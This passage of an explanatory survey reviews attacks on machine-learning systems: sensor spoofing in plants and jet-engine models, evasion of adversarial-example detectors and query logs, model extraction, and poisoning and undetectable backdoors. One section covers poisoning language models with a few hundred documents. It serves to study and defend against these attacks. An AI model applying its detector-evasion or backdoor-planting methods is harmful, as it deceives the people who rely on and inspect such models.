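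Redundant sensors help most when an attacker can reach only some of them. Three thermometers that send their data over the same cable give little protection against someone who controls the cable. A separate connection or a handheld thermometer would help, but Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) note in *Grounds for Suspicion* that adding sensors to an industrial system is often hard and expensive.

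### Checking readings against physics

Physical laws can connect the readings of sensors that measure different things. If 10 cubic metres of liquid flow into a tank each hour and 9 flow out, the level should rise. If the level sensor shows no change, either it or one of the flow meters is wrong. But a flow meter accurate to 1% could be off by 0.1 cubic metres an hour, and an attacker who hides a rise at that rate can add 3.4 cubic metres in 34 hours. A cumulative-sum test would detect a mismatch that lasted that long, but it would also flag a flow meter that was slightly out of calibration.

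Azzam and colleagues simulated such an attack on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard computer model of a chemical plant. Their attacker slowly lowered the reported liquid level in the reactor, so the controller kept raising the real level. The reactor overflowed 34 hours after the attack began. The chi-squared alarm, which already used a model of the plant to predict the readings, did not go off before the level crossed the safety limit. In a second simulation, the alarm went off almost at the moment of an overflow, and in a third, it did not go off before excessive pressure built up.

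They propose using the physical model in a different way. Their program uses the alarm's settings to calculate how far the plant's true state could be from the estimate during a hidden attack. It then checks whether any of these states could become unsafe within a chosen time horizon. With a horizon of about 15 minutes, the program gave a warning in 91% of the cases where an attack went on to cause damage before the alarm, and in 4% of the cases where the alarm went off in time. Longer horizons gave more false warnings.

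A warning means that a hidden attack could cause damage from the plant's current state, whether or not one is under way. Every simulation behind these percentages included an attack, so the results don't show how often operators would receive warnings when there is none.

### The NASA engine experiments

In 2019, Mode and colleagues published what they believed was the first study of sensor attacks on maintenance models based on deep learning. They used C-MAPSS, a collection published by NASA of simulated jet engine histories. The engines have 21 sensors and run until they develop a fault.

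The researchers trained three networks to predict each engine's remaining life. The convolutional neural network (CNN) detects local patterns in the readings. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) process the readings in order and carry information forward. The researchers altered the readings of three of the 21 sensors, two for temperature and one for pressure, from hour 130 of each engine's life. They added either a random amount between 0.01% and 0.05% of the reading or a constant 0.02%. Some attacks lasted until the end of the engine's life and others for 20 hours.

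The table shows the root-mean-square error in hours, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors. It covers the 37 test engines with more than 130 hours of data.

| Network | No attack | Random, to the end | Constant, to the end | Random, 20 hours | Constant, 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 7.5 | 139.2 | 85.1 | 46.9 | 31.5 |
| LSTM | 6.1 | Plotted only | Plotted only | Plotted only | Plotted only |
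| GRU | 5.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 | 19.3 | 17.6 |

Mode and colleagues chart the LSTM's errors under attack without giving the numbers, but say that the CNN suffered most and the GRU least. Even the GRU's error more than tripled after 20 hours of false readings. A version of the GRU that used 70 hours of readings instead of 80 was less accurate without an attack, with an error of 6.9 hours, but the attacks affected it less.

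For one engine, the GRU and the LSTM predicted about 200 remaining hours during an attack while the true figure was falling below 100, so staff might have decided that no maintenance was due. The CNN's prediction jumped even higher, above its value for the new engine, and Mode and colleagues think staff would be more likely to suspect a fault. After 20 hours of false readings, the predictions took more than 45 hours to recover, probably because the false readings remained in the network's input window.

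A sudden jump in an engine's predicted remaining life reveals the attack, since a worn engine does not gain life unless somebody repairs it. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) builds this rule into a check on maintenance agents, because a fixed range of allowed predictions would miss an attacker who makes a failing machine look healthier. In its C-MAPSS tests, an adaptive attack evaded a standard statistical detector, included for comparison, on half of the windows. A patient attacker could try to avoid a jump by starting before the wear becomes visible. The prediction would then stay at its cap, as it does for any healthy engine, and would not break the rule. The operator might still become suspicious if the engine seemed new long after similar ones had worn out.

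Mode and colleagues call their attacks stealthy because the altered readings stay within the range on the sensor's data sheet. This is a range rule like the lender's, and it is weak. They did not run a chi-squared alarm or a cumulative-sum test, or compare the three altered sensors with the other 18.

A 0.02% change in a sensor's readings is easier to detect when the readings normally vary less. Suppose a temperature sensor reads about 640 degrees and its residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The change is then 0.13 degrees, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a test of the average residual would need roughly 100 readings to detect it. An engine that fails at hour 192 provides only 62 hourly readings after hour 130. The attack might therefore succeed before the test had enough data, but that depends on the noise in the actual sensors.

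### Simulated engines and real plants

The C-MAPSS results show that small changes in a few sensors can badly mislead a network fitted to sensor histories, even when the attacker calculates those changes without using the network's internals. The results are weaker evidence of how large the errors would be in a real plant. Ordinary industrial thermometers often have calibration errors larger than 0.05%. If a real maintenance model were as sensitive as these networks, it would probably make large mistakes without any attacker, and engineers would have to correct it or stop using it. A model trained on the less regular data of real machines might be less sensitive, or simply less accurate.

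The C-MAPSS training data also differ from real engine data. They provide complete histories of many engines of one type, each with an exact time of failure. Airlines try to repair engines before they fail, so most real histories end before failure, and each engine has its own record of repairs and flying conditions. A model for real engines has fewer exact labels to learn from, so its normal errors may be larger, which would make the additional errors from an attack harder to notice.

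The simulations also leave out how staff might respond. Mode and colleagues changed recorded readings and measured the new predictions, but nobody had to decide whether to ground an aircraft. A mechanic who sees the prediction double overnight may check the engine, and a routine inspection may find the wear regardless of the prediction. The chemical-plant simulations are more realistic in that they include the controller's response to false readings, but they also leave out an operator who could look into the tank.

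Mode and colleagues argue that an attacker with access to an aircraft's internal network might tamper with maintenance data instead of the flight systems because false maintenance data could pass as normal, while existing defences would probably notice a direct attack on navigation or landing systems. Their experiments show that the false data would mislead the model, but not that an airline's other checks would miss it.

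## Software that screens inputs and query logs

The chi-squared alarm in a plant compares each sensor reading with a prediction. Other software screens a predictive model's inputs in a similar way, before anyone acts on the output. Some programs examine one input at a time for signs of tampering. Others log customers' queries to the model and look for patterns across them.

### Three designs for a detector

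Suppose a hospital's model classifies a scan as healthy, and the hospital wants to know whether someone has added noise to the image. A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called features. One detector design stores the features of many normal scans and flags any scan whose features lie far from them. A common measure of this distance, the Mahalanobis distance, is the square root of the z that the sensor alarm uses for several sensors.

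Another design blurs the scan slightly or adds random noise, then checks whether the prediction changes. Some versions switch off random parts of the network instead. Many attacks push a scan only just across the boundary between two classes, so a small disturbance may push it back. Most normal scans lie further from the boundary, so their predictions are less likely to change.

The developer can also train a second classifier to tell normal images from altered ones. It learns the traces left by the attacks in its training data, so it may miss attacks that leave different traces.

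### Ten detectors and an attacker who knew about them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They first ran a strong attack that did not account for the detector, then adaptive attacks that used full knowledge of it. The table shows five of the results.

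| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Second classifier that examines the image | Catches about 98% on digits; on photographs, 70% at a 40% false-alarm rate | Always evades it, with changes about 10% larger on digits |
| Second classifier that examines inner layers | Catches 81% on photographs, at a 28% false-alarm rate | Evades it, with changes 34% larger but still invisible |
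| Kernel density, which measures how many normal images have similar features | Works on digits, fails on photographs | Evades it on digits, with changes that begin to be visible |
| Random switching-off of units (dropout) | Catches 75% on digits and 95% on photographs | Evades it 98% of the time |
| Blurring | Corrects 80% of the weaker attacks on digits | Evades it with no larger changes |

One statistical detector worked on the digits because their border pixels are almost always black and ordinary attacks alter them. The photographs have no such border, and the detector found no difference between the originals and the altered versions. Another test compared whole batches of images and missed the attack even with 10,000 altered photographs. Since evidence accumulates across images, this failure is probably due more to the test than to the photographs.

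The dropout detector held up best. Attackers had to make changes about five times as large on photographs, though people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the altered images, but their second succeeded. If they had stopped after the first, the detector would have looked far stronger than it was, so how much an adaptive test shows depends on how hard the testers try to break the defense.

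Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers test every detector against an attacker who knows about it and report its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) re-examined more published defences and again found the original security tests inadequate.

### Tramèr's reduction

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that detecting an altered image is only slightly easier than classifying it correctly, even though a detector just has to refuse an answer.

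Tramèr's theorem concerns detectors, models that can either classify an input or reject it. A detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it classifies the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or still classifies it correctly. Tramèr converts any such detector into an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2.

1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, give the class it names.
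2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and give that image's class. If there is none, guess.

For example, a detector may be robust on a scan that shows a tumour as long as no pixel changes by more than 8 brightness levels. This means that it accepts the original scan and correctly classifies every image it accepts within that range. If an attacker changes the pixels by up to 4 levels and the detector accepts the altered scan, the classification is therefore correct. If the detector rejects the altered scan, the classifier searches for an accepted image within 4 levels of it. The search will succeed because the original is in that range. Any image it finds is within 8 levels of the original and is therefore classified correctly, so the classifier outputs "tumour" in both cases.

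The same is true of error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

The classifier is too slow to use. For a scan of only 100 by 100 pixels, with nine possible values for each pixel, the search covers 9¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ images, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for neural networks in general. Tramèr offers the theorem as a test of plausibility instead. For a detector with published error rates, he estimates

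robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on normal images)

and compares the result with the best known classifier at half the distance. One detector for the CIFAR-10 photographs claimed a robust accuracy of 75%, while the best classifier at half its distance managed 30%. Of the 14 published detectors he examined, 12 implied a classifier well beyond the best then known.

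Tramèr cannot rule out that a slow classifier might be better than a fast one, but he points to evidence that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than computing time. The usual methods already reach perfect accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training images, but they fail on new images. His construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, so if the claim for the detector were true, it would also be a breakthrough in classification. Most of the 12 papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of them.

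The theory closely fits the results for defences with a mathematical guarantee. The best guaranteed detector at 8 brightness levels had a robust accuracy of 37%, and the best guaranteed classifier at 4 levels had 39%.

The theorem allows for useful detectors. A detector may cover twice the distance that a classifier can, and it may catch every attacker who does not know about it. The proof requires a distance measure in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure of a patch stuck onto an image, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, does not meet this condition.

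This kind of robustness is unattainable on a loan form, because an applicant who falsely declares a debt share of 39% can submit the same form as one whose debt share really is 39%.

### Medical images that are easy to alter and easy to detect

Detectors seemed to work better on medical images than in other areas. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, studied models that classify photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. These models could be fooled with smaller alterations than models for everyday photographs, but simple detectors reached an area under the curve above 0.98 against four standard attacks. Ma and colleagues attribute the detectors' success to changes spread over wide regions outside the diseased area, which give the altered images unusual features.

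An area under the ROC curve of 0.98 does not guarantee a useful alarm. If 2% of normal images looked more suspicious than every altered image, and the other 98% looked less suspicious than every altered image, the area would be 0.98, but the detector would catch no altered images at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The larger problem is that the attacks were not designed to evade the detectors. Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, repeated the test with an attack that also kept the image's features within the normal range. The table gives the area under the curve for six detectors. No pixel changed by more than one brightness level.

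| Detector | Retina, standard attack | Retina, adaptive attack | Chest X-ray, standard attack | Chest X-ray, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.990 | 0.742 | 1.000 | 0.731 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.996 | 0.064 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (spacing of similar images) | 0.998 | 0.783 | 1.000 | 0.486 |
| Support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.286 | 1.000 | 0.167 |
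| Neural network | 1.000 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.318 |
| Dropout | 0.589 | 0.374 | 0.499 | 0.261 |

An area near zero means the altered images looked more normal than the real ones. A hospital could try flagging images that look too normal, but an attacker who knew of this rule could aim for the middle of the normal range.

Yao and colleagues attribute both findings to the same weakness. Small changes to a medical image move its features a long way, so a careless attack pushes them far outside the normal range, but a careful attacker has room to bring them back. An attacker who knew the network's design but not its weights also evaded most of the detectors on retina images, using changes of up to four brightness levels. Evading the detectors reduced the share of images that fooled the diagnostic model from 83% to 68%. A later paper, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*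 (2023), draws the same conclusion about medical detectors that rely on unusual features.

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) compared five detectors on cancer images in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*. All five were second classifiers, trained on normal images and on images altered by one standard attack. Against the many-step PGD attack, with changes of up to 0.004, the best detector correctly judged 100% of CT images, 100% of mammograms and 90.0% of brain MRI images. The weakest scored 90.6%, 67.1% and 86.9%. All five did worse on smaller changes, though those changes also harmed the diagnosis less.

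Joel and colleagues also measured how much detection improves the diagnosis itself, on a test set that was half normal and half altered.

| Protection | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detector removes suspicious images | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

Neither method was consistently better, and combining them helped only on CT. None of the attacks tried to evade the detector, so the figures apply to an attacker who does not know the detector exists.

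A detector also has to measure the right features. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) examined altered CT images of an acrylic test object. Successful attacks left most overall image statistics stable but consistently shifted certain texture features.

### A radiology detector with an untested claim

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposes a detector that needs no training. It adds faint random noise to an image eight times and takes the median change in the model's prediction. It flags the image if the median change is more than twice the standard deviation seen with normal images.

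The tests covered chest X-rays, brain MRI images and retina photographs, with three diagnostic models and four standard attacks. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of the altered images at a false-alarm rate of 3.0%. The abstract's figure of up to 99.8% matches only one of the 36 combinations of image type, model and attack. If one scan in 10,000 were altered, a hospital would see roughly 300 false alarms for every attack detected.

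These averages leave out attacks that failed to change the diagnosis, which is defensible because a failed attack does the patient no harm. In a separate test that kept all 624 chest X-rays, including those on which the attack failed, the detector caught 86.1%.

In their conclusion, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska refer to "the inability to craft an adaptive attack", although they did not try to craft one. They argue that an alteration that survives noise is hard to make, but Carlini and Wagner had already evaded a detector based on random disturbance 98% of the time.

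Their standard attacks were also unusually easy for the detector to catch, because each stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed, leaving the image close to the boundary, where a little noise can push it back. Results from the dropout detector in Yao's study suggest that this effect is large. On retina images, that detector reached an area of 0.93 against an attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change, but only 0.59 and 0.62 against two attacks that take many steps, probably because these move the image further past the boundary. An attacker who keeps going after the diagnosis changes might therefore evade the noise test without knowing about it.

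Tramèr's formula gives another reason for doubt. For one of the models, the detector caught 99.3% of PGD attacks on chest X-rays, with 2.9% false alarms, and the model misclassified 6% of normal images. If no attack of that size could do better, the model and detector together would have a robust accuracy of at least 90%, and a classifier could be equally robust to changes half as large. That would be remarkable for a model trained only on unaltered images. The experiments support only the narrower claim that the noise test catches many standard attacks by people who stop at the first success.

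### Linking queries in a log

A black-box attacker may need hundreds of trial inputs. Each can look harmless, but together they stand out because few customers submit the same scan 500 times with different noise. Stateful detection records past queries so that it can link them. For each new query, the software computes a compact fingerprint that changes only slightly when the image does, then counts how many stored fingerprints are close to it.

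Suppose a company's model classifies photographs of moles and receives 10,000 a day. The software raises an alarm when a new photograph resembles at least six of the previous 10,000. An attacker who sends 500 versions of one photograph in an afternoon sets off the alarm with the seventh. If he spreads them out at five a day, he never sets it off and finishes in 100 days.

The company could compare each photograph with the last million instead, which covers 100 days. The patient attacker would then set off the alarm on his second day. But if two unrelated photographs have a one-in-a-million chance of looking alike to the software, each new photograph will match an average of one stored photograph by coincidence. About 0.06% will match six or more, causing about six false alarms a day. Clinics that resend the same picture would cause more.

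The software also has to compare queries across accounts, because an attacker can otherwise spread his queries over several of them. Attackers can also adapt to the fingerprinting. An attacker may be able to crop or rotate each version of an image so that the fingerprints no longer match, although he may then learn less from the model's answers about the image he wants to use.

An attacker can avoid sending a series of queries that a log could link by preparing the altered image on a substitute model and submitting it once. Carlini and Wagner tested this method by training two digit classifiers on separate halves of the data. Of the images they prepared to fool one classifier, 98% also fooled the other, though the changes had to be about two and a half times as large as in a direct attack. When they gave each classifier a second classifier as a detector, 98% of the attacks still succeeded,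 with changes only 4% larger. The method may be less reliable when the attacker's data or network differ more from the target's.

White-box attackers don't need trial queries either, so stateful detection covers only one way of making an adversarial example, and it works best against attackers in a hurry.

### Extraction and privacy attacks

A log matters more for model extraction and privacy attacks because they cause no wrong decisions that anyone could notice. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on extracting image classifiers. They describe the number of queries as the usual measure of an attack's efficiency, and judge its success by the substitute model's accuracy, how often it agrees with the original, and how many adversarial examples prepared on it also fool the original.

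The traces an attack leaves depend on where the attacker gets his inputs. Some attacks use images unrelated to the model's task, such as holiday pictures sent to the mole classifier, which would be easy to spot. Others generate artificial images or use data from the same population as the model's training data. If the attacker's mole photographs follow the same distribution as those from ordinary clinics, the total variation distance between the two distributions of single queries is zero, and no test of a single query's content can tell them apart.

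The company can still count queries. If a clinic normally sends 200 photographs a month, an account that sends 50,000 stands out. An attacker could send the same number from 250 accounts, 200 from each, so the company would need other evidence, such as shared payment details. Counting queries doesn't help protect a very simple model, such as the lender's scoring formula, which an applicant can recover from three applications.

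Returning only a class, with no score, gives the attacker less information per query but does not prevent extraction, since many of the attacks that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed use class labels alone. Other attackers measure a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or response time, which an ordinary query log does not record.

Privacy attacks can leave even less evidence. Suppose someone wants to know whether a particular patient's scan was used to train a cancer model, which would suggest she had been treated at the hospital. Models tend to give higher confidence scores to cases they were trained on, so he may learn something by submitting her scan once and reading the score. The model gives its normal answer, and the log shows one genuine scan. The hospital has no record of what he guessed or whether he was right.

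## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors

Even if a lender screens every application and logs every query, an attacker, perhaps the model's supplier, may have corrupted the model before the lender began using it.

### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

In the earlier loan example, an attacker planted training records in which borrowers with many late payments and a declared debt share of exactly 13.7% had all repaid. Suppose the lender tests the finished model on 10,000 past applications held out of the training data, 200 of which have seven or more late payments. The table compares the backdoored model with a clean one, using invented figures.

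| Test | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary applications | 84% correct | 84% correct |
| The 200 with seven or more late payments | Refuses 200 | Refuses 200 |
| The same 200 with the debt share changed to 13.7% | Refuses 200 | Refuses 3 |

Only the last test reveals the backdoor, and the lender cannot run it without knowing the trigger. If one applicant in 500 happens to declare 13.7%, the 200 applications contain an average of 0.4 with the trigger. Even if one were present, it would add only one error to the 1,600 the model already makes.

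With only two features, the lender could find the trigger by trying every combination. Debt shares from 0 to 60% in steps of 0.1 percentage points, combined with ten possible numbers of late payments, give about 6,000 forms. A form with ten fields and 100 possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations, which is too many to try, so detection programs need a more efficient search. Neural Cleanse, a common benchmark, computes the smallest change that pushes inputs into each class and flags a possible backdoor if one class needs an unusually small change. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) note in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* that Neural Cleanse works against triggers confined to a small patch but can miss those spread across the whole image.

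### How many records an attacker needs

The most precise counts of how many poisoned samples an attack needs come from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents reliably planted a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 did not. The larger models trained on far more clean text, but this did not weaken the attack, even though the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and only 0.00016% of the largest's.

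*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment in which replacing 0.001% of the training text with misinformation made medical language models produce more harmful content, without consistently lowering their scores on standard benchmarks. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) demonstrates an attack on a predictive model, using 50 poisoned images against a classifier trained on PathMNIST, a standard collection of pathology images. The attacker does not need to change any labels, so a pathologist who checked them might find nothing wrong.

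These counts suggest that spot checks of training data are weak. If 50 of 100,000 images are poisoned and an expert examines 1,000 at random, the chance of the sample containing at least one poisoned image is 39%. If 250 of 10 million records are poisoned, the chance of finding one in a random sample of 1,000 is 2.5%. A lender cannot use these counts to work out how many false loans would corrupt a credit model, which depends partly on how flexible the model is.

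### Gradual poisoning through retraining

If the owner regularly retrains the model on new data, an attacker can poison the data gradually. Rubinstein and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" attack in 2009. They tested it on a detector that periodically relearned what normal traffic on a large network looked like, while the attacker added a little more traffic each time.

Suppose a company's detector flags a laptop if it sends over 20% more data in a day than its daily average for the previous week. The laptop normally sends 100 megabytes a day, and an attacker's malware is meant to send another 100. If the malware sends the full amount from the start, the detector flags the laptop on the first day. If the malware raises the laptop's total by 10% a week, the laptop sends 214 megabytes a day after eight weeks without an alarm, ignoring ordinary variation. A limit fixed at 120 megabytes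 would catch the malware in the second week, but after ten months, it would also flag a laptop whose legitimate traffic grew by 2% a month.

A ring of borrowers could do something similar to a lender, at some expense. Its members apply with scores just under the cutoff of 60, take out small loans and repay them all. When the lender refits the model, such borrowers look safer and the cutoff moves to 62. The ring then repeats this just under 62. After five rounds the cutoff is 70, and the ring's members take out large loans and default. Each refit moved the cutoff by only two points, which could pass for ordinary drift. The lender would be more likely to notice if it also compared the new model with the one from five refits earlier.

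### One neuron that responds to one input

An attacker who can edit a finished network doesn't need to poison any data. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2024), in *The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks*, consider an owner who keeps a secret validation set and regularly checks that the network still gives the same outputs on it. The attacker might be a disgruntled developer, or someone who shares altered copies of a public model. A stealth attack succeeds if the output changes by no more than ε on every validation case and by at least Δ on a trigger input that the attacker has chosen. In the simplest version, the attacker adds one neuron:

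new output = old output + D · max(0, w·x − b)

Here x is the list of features the network has computed from the input, w is the neuron's weights, b is its threshold and D is a constant. The attack has three steps.

1. Pick a random direction in the space of features.
2. Find an input whose features lie far out in that direction. This is the trigger.
3. Set w and b so that the neuron outputs zero unless an input's features reach nearly as far in that direction as the trigger's.

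The attack works because very little of a sphere's surface lies far out in any given direction when the space has many dimensions. On an ordinary sphere, 35% of the surface lies more than 0.3 of the radius out in a given direction, but in 200 dimensions less than 0.001% lies that far out. The validation cases are therefore very unlikely to activate the neuron, even though the attacker has never seen them. If none does, their outputs stay exactly the same, and the owner's check cannot reveal the attack.

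Tyukin and colleagues calculate an attack's minimum chances of success against a network with 200 features and 2,500 validation cases. These chances depend on how closely the attacker can match the features he wants the trigger to have. The last column assumes that the validation cases are drawn at random and do not cluster too tightly.

| Error in the trigger's features | Any validation set | Random validation set |
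|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 99.0% |
| 10% | No guarantee | 88.6% |
| 15% | No guarantee | 53.3% |

Collecting more validation cases helps the owner only slowly. In the middle column, the maximum risk of failure is proportional to the number of cases, so at a 1% error the owner would need about 57,000 cases to remove the attacker's guarantee. The attacker could then restore it by choosing a trigger further out.

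An extra neuron might be easy to notice, so Tyukin and colleagues also replaced an existing one that had little influence on the output. The replacement worked consistently on networks with the same design but different random starting weights.

The owner could still defend the network by keeping a hash of the approved weights, as a hospital can for its scans, and comparing it with a hash of the current weights. He could also remove every neuron that outputs zero on all the validation cases. This leaves the results on those cases unchanged and removes the simplest version of the attack, but it could harm the network's performance on rare, legitimate inputs.

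### The distinguishing game

A hash cannot reveal a backdoor that the supplier planted during training, because there is no clean version of the model to compare with. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train its loan model. The company secretly charges applicants to tell them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, to guarantee approval.

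Their definition of undetectability compares two training programs. Train is the honest procedure that the bank expects. Backdoor returns a model and a secret key, and with the key a further program, Activate, can turn an input into a very similar one that the model classifies differently. An inspector receives a model from either Train or Backdoor and decides whether to raise an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every inspection program that runs in a feasible time,

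| P(alarm, given Backdoor) − P(alarm, given Train) | is negligible

"Feasible" means the running time grows no faster than some power of n, a security parameter that works like the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of 1/n.

The difference is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Total variation distance limits this difference for every possible test, whereas this definition covers only tests that finish in a feasible time. The two kinds of model could be far apart in total variation and still be impossible to tell apart with any feasible test, just as an encrypted message differs from random noise but looks the same to anyone without the key.

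A backdoor is black-box undetectable if inspectors who can only submit inputs and see the outputs can't feasibly detect it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a supplier can plant such a backdoor with any training procedure, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. The supplier adds a circuit to the model that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest. If it is, the circuit gives the output the supplier wants. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the signing key, so test inputs won't set off the backdoor. Studying inputs that did set it off doesn't help anyone create new ones either.

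White-box undetectability means that even an inspector who can read every weight cannot feasibly detect the backdoor. The signature circuit does not meet this standard, because such an inspector could find it. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve white-box undetectability only for particular networks with one hidden layer of random weights. In one construction, based on a method called random Fourier features, the supplier follows the bank's procedure and uses the bank's data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then reverses the classification. Detecting the pattern would be at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which are also the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The other construction, for ReLU networks, assumes that it is hard to detect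 a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of random data, a problem called sparse PCA.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained in any way, provided that even honest suppliers scramble their models before delivery to protect trade secrets. The result depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful form of scrambling that is still far too slow for practical use. A bank could also avoid this attack by refusing scrambled models.

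The theorems also have practical limits. An input must have room for a signature, which typically takes hundreds of bits. A scan has plenty of room, but a loan form with ten four-digit numbers holds only about 130 bits, and fewer if the lender rounds the numbers. With the Fourier network, an outsider who sees one input before and after the supplier alters it can get the key by subtracting one version from the other.

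### What the 2026 papers add

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger kind of undetectability, which holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing time. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), where n is the number of input values and m is the smaller number of first-layer outputs. For a scan with a million pixels and a first layer with 100 outputs, this is 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Any inspection of the weights would then flag backdoored models at most about one percentage point more often than honest ones.

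The attacker must train the model himself, but he changes only how he draws the random weights of the first layer. That layer must stay fixed during training, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

The secret in this backdoor is a pattern that the trainer can add to any input, changing the input a lot while leaving the output almost the same, whereas the earlier backdoors turn a refusal into an approval through a small change. Honestly trained networks of this type have such patterns too, but finding one is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The trainer's only advantage is that he knows one, so there is almost nothing in the weights for an inspector to find. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an honest trainer could use the same secret to prove that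 he made the model.

The random first layer is a serious restriction, because most suppliers train all their layers. Choudhary and colleagues instead alter the weights of ordinary image classifiers after training. They hide a pattern in a few coordinates of the last layers and cover it with random noise. On a standard set of photographs, the trigger produced the attacker's chosen class in 93.5% to 99.6% of cases, depending on the network. Across all their datasets and networks, three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than chance.

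Their proof shows that telling the backdoored network from the original network plus noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA, but it does not cover telling the backdoored network from the original without noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that normal training does not produce a network with added noise. The attack also lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, so a buyer who knew the original's accuracy might notice the drop in an ordinary test.

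Eggen and colleagues build a backdoor from directions that the network has already learned, instead of adding foreign noise. To make the network mistake one class for another, they find the direction in its internal features that best separates the two. They amplify this direction in a layer just before the output, then merge that layer into the output layer so that the design looks unchanged. The attack succeeded on everyday photographs and biomedical images, and none of five defences stopped it without making the model unusable. But the researchers only conjecture that the attack is undetectable, and they assume that the buyer has no clean copy of the model to compare.

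| Work | Attacker | Support for undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature circuit | Trainer, or anyone who can rebuild the model | Proof for black-box inspection |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Trainer who controls the random numbers | Proof for feasible white-box inspection |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Supplier of scrambled models | Proof for feasible white-box inspection |
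| Bogdanov and colleagues | Trainer who controls the random numbers | Proof for any white-box inspection, up to a small advantage |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Supplier who edits a trained model | Proof for feasible white-box inspection, but only relative to a noisy copy |
| Eggen and colleagues | Training service | Conjecture and tests of known defences |

### Reconstructing a planted trigger

All the attackers in the table control the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison data cannot get the same protection. The paper considers attacks in which the model learns what counts as a trigger only from the labels of training examples.

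The proof relies on the fact that poisoning trains the model to recognise a trigger rule. If 300 labelled examples are enough to do this, a defender with 300 examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a rule too complex for any feasible procedure to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the secret rule was simple, but neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

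The result is most useful once an attack is known. A bank that had collected several hundred fraudulent applications with the trigger could learn to recognise new ones. If the bank doesn't yet suspect a backdoor, it has no labelled triggers to learn from, and the theorem does not show that it could detect or remove the backdoor. The theorem also doesn't cover training inputs that the attacker has optimised, so it seems not to apply to the attack with 50 pathology images.

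### Removing a backdoor without finding it

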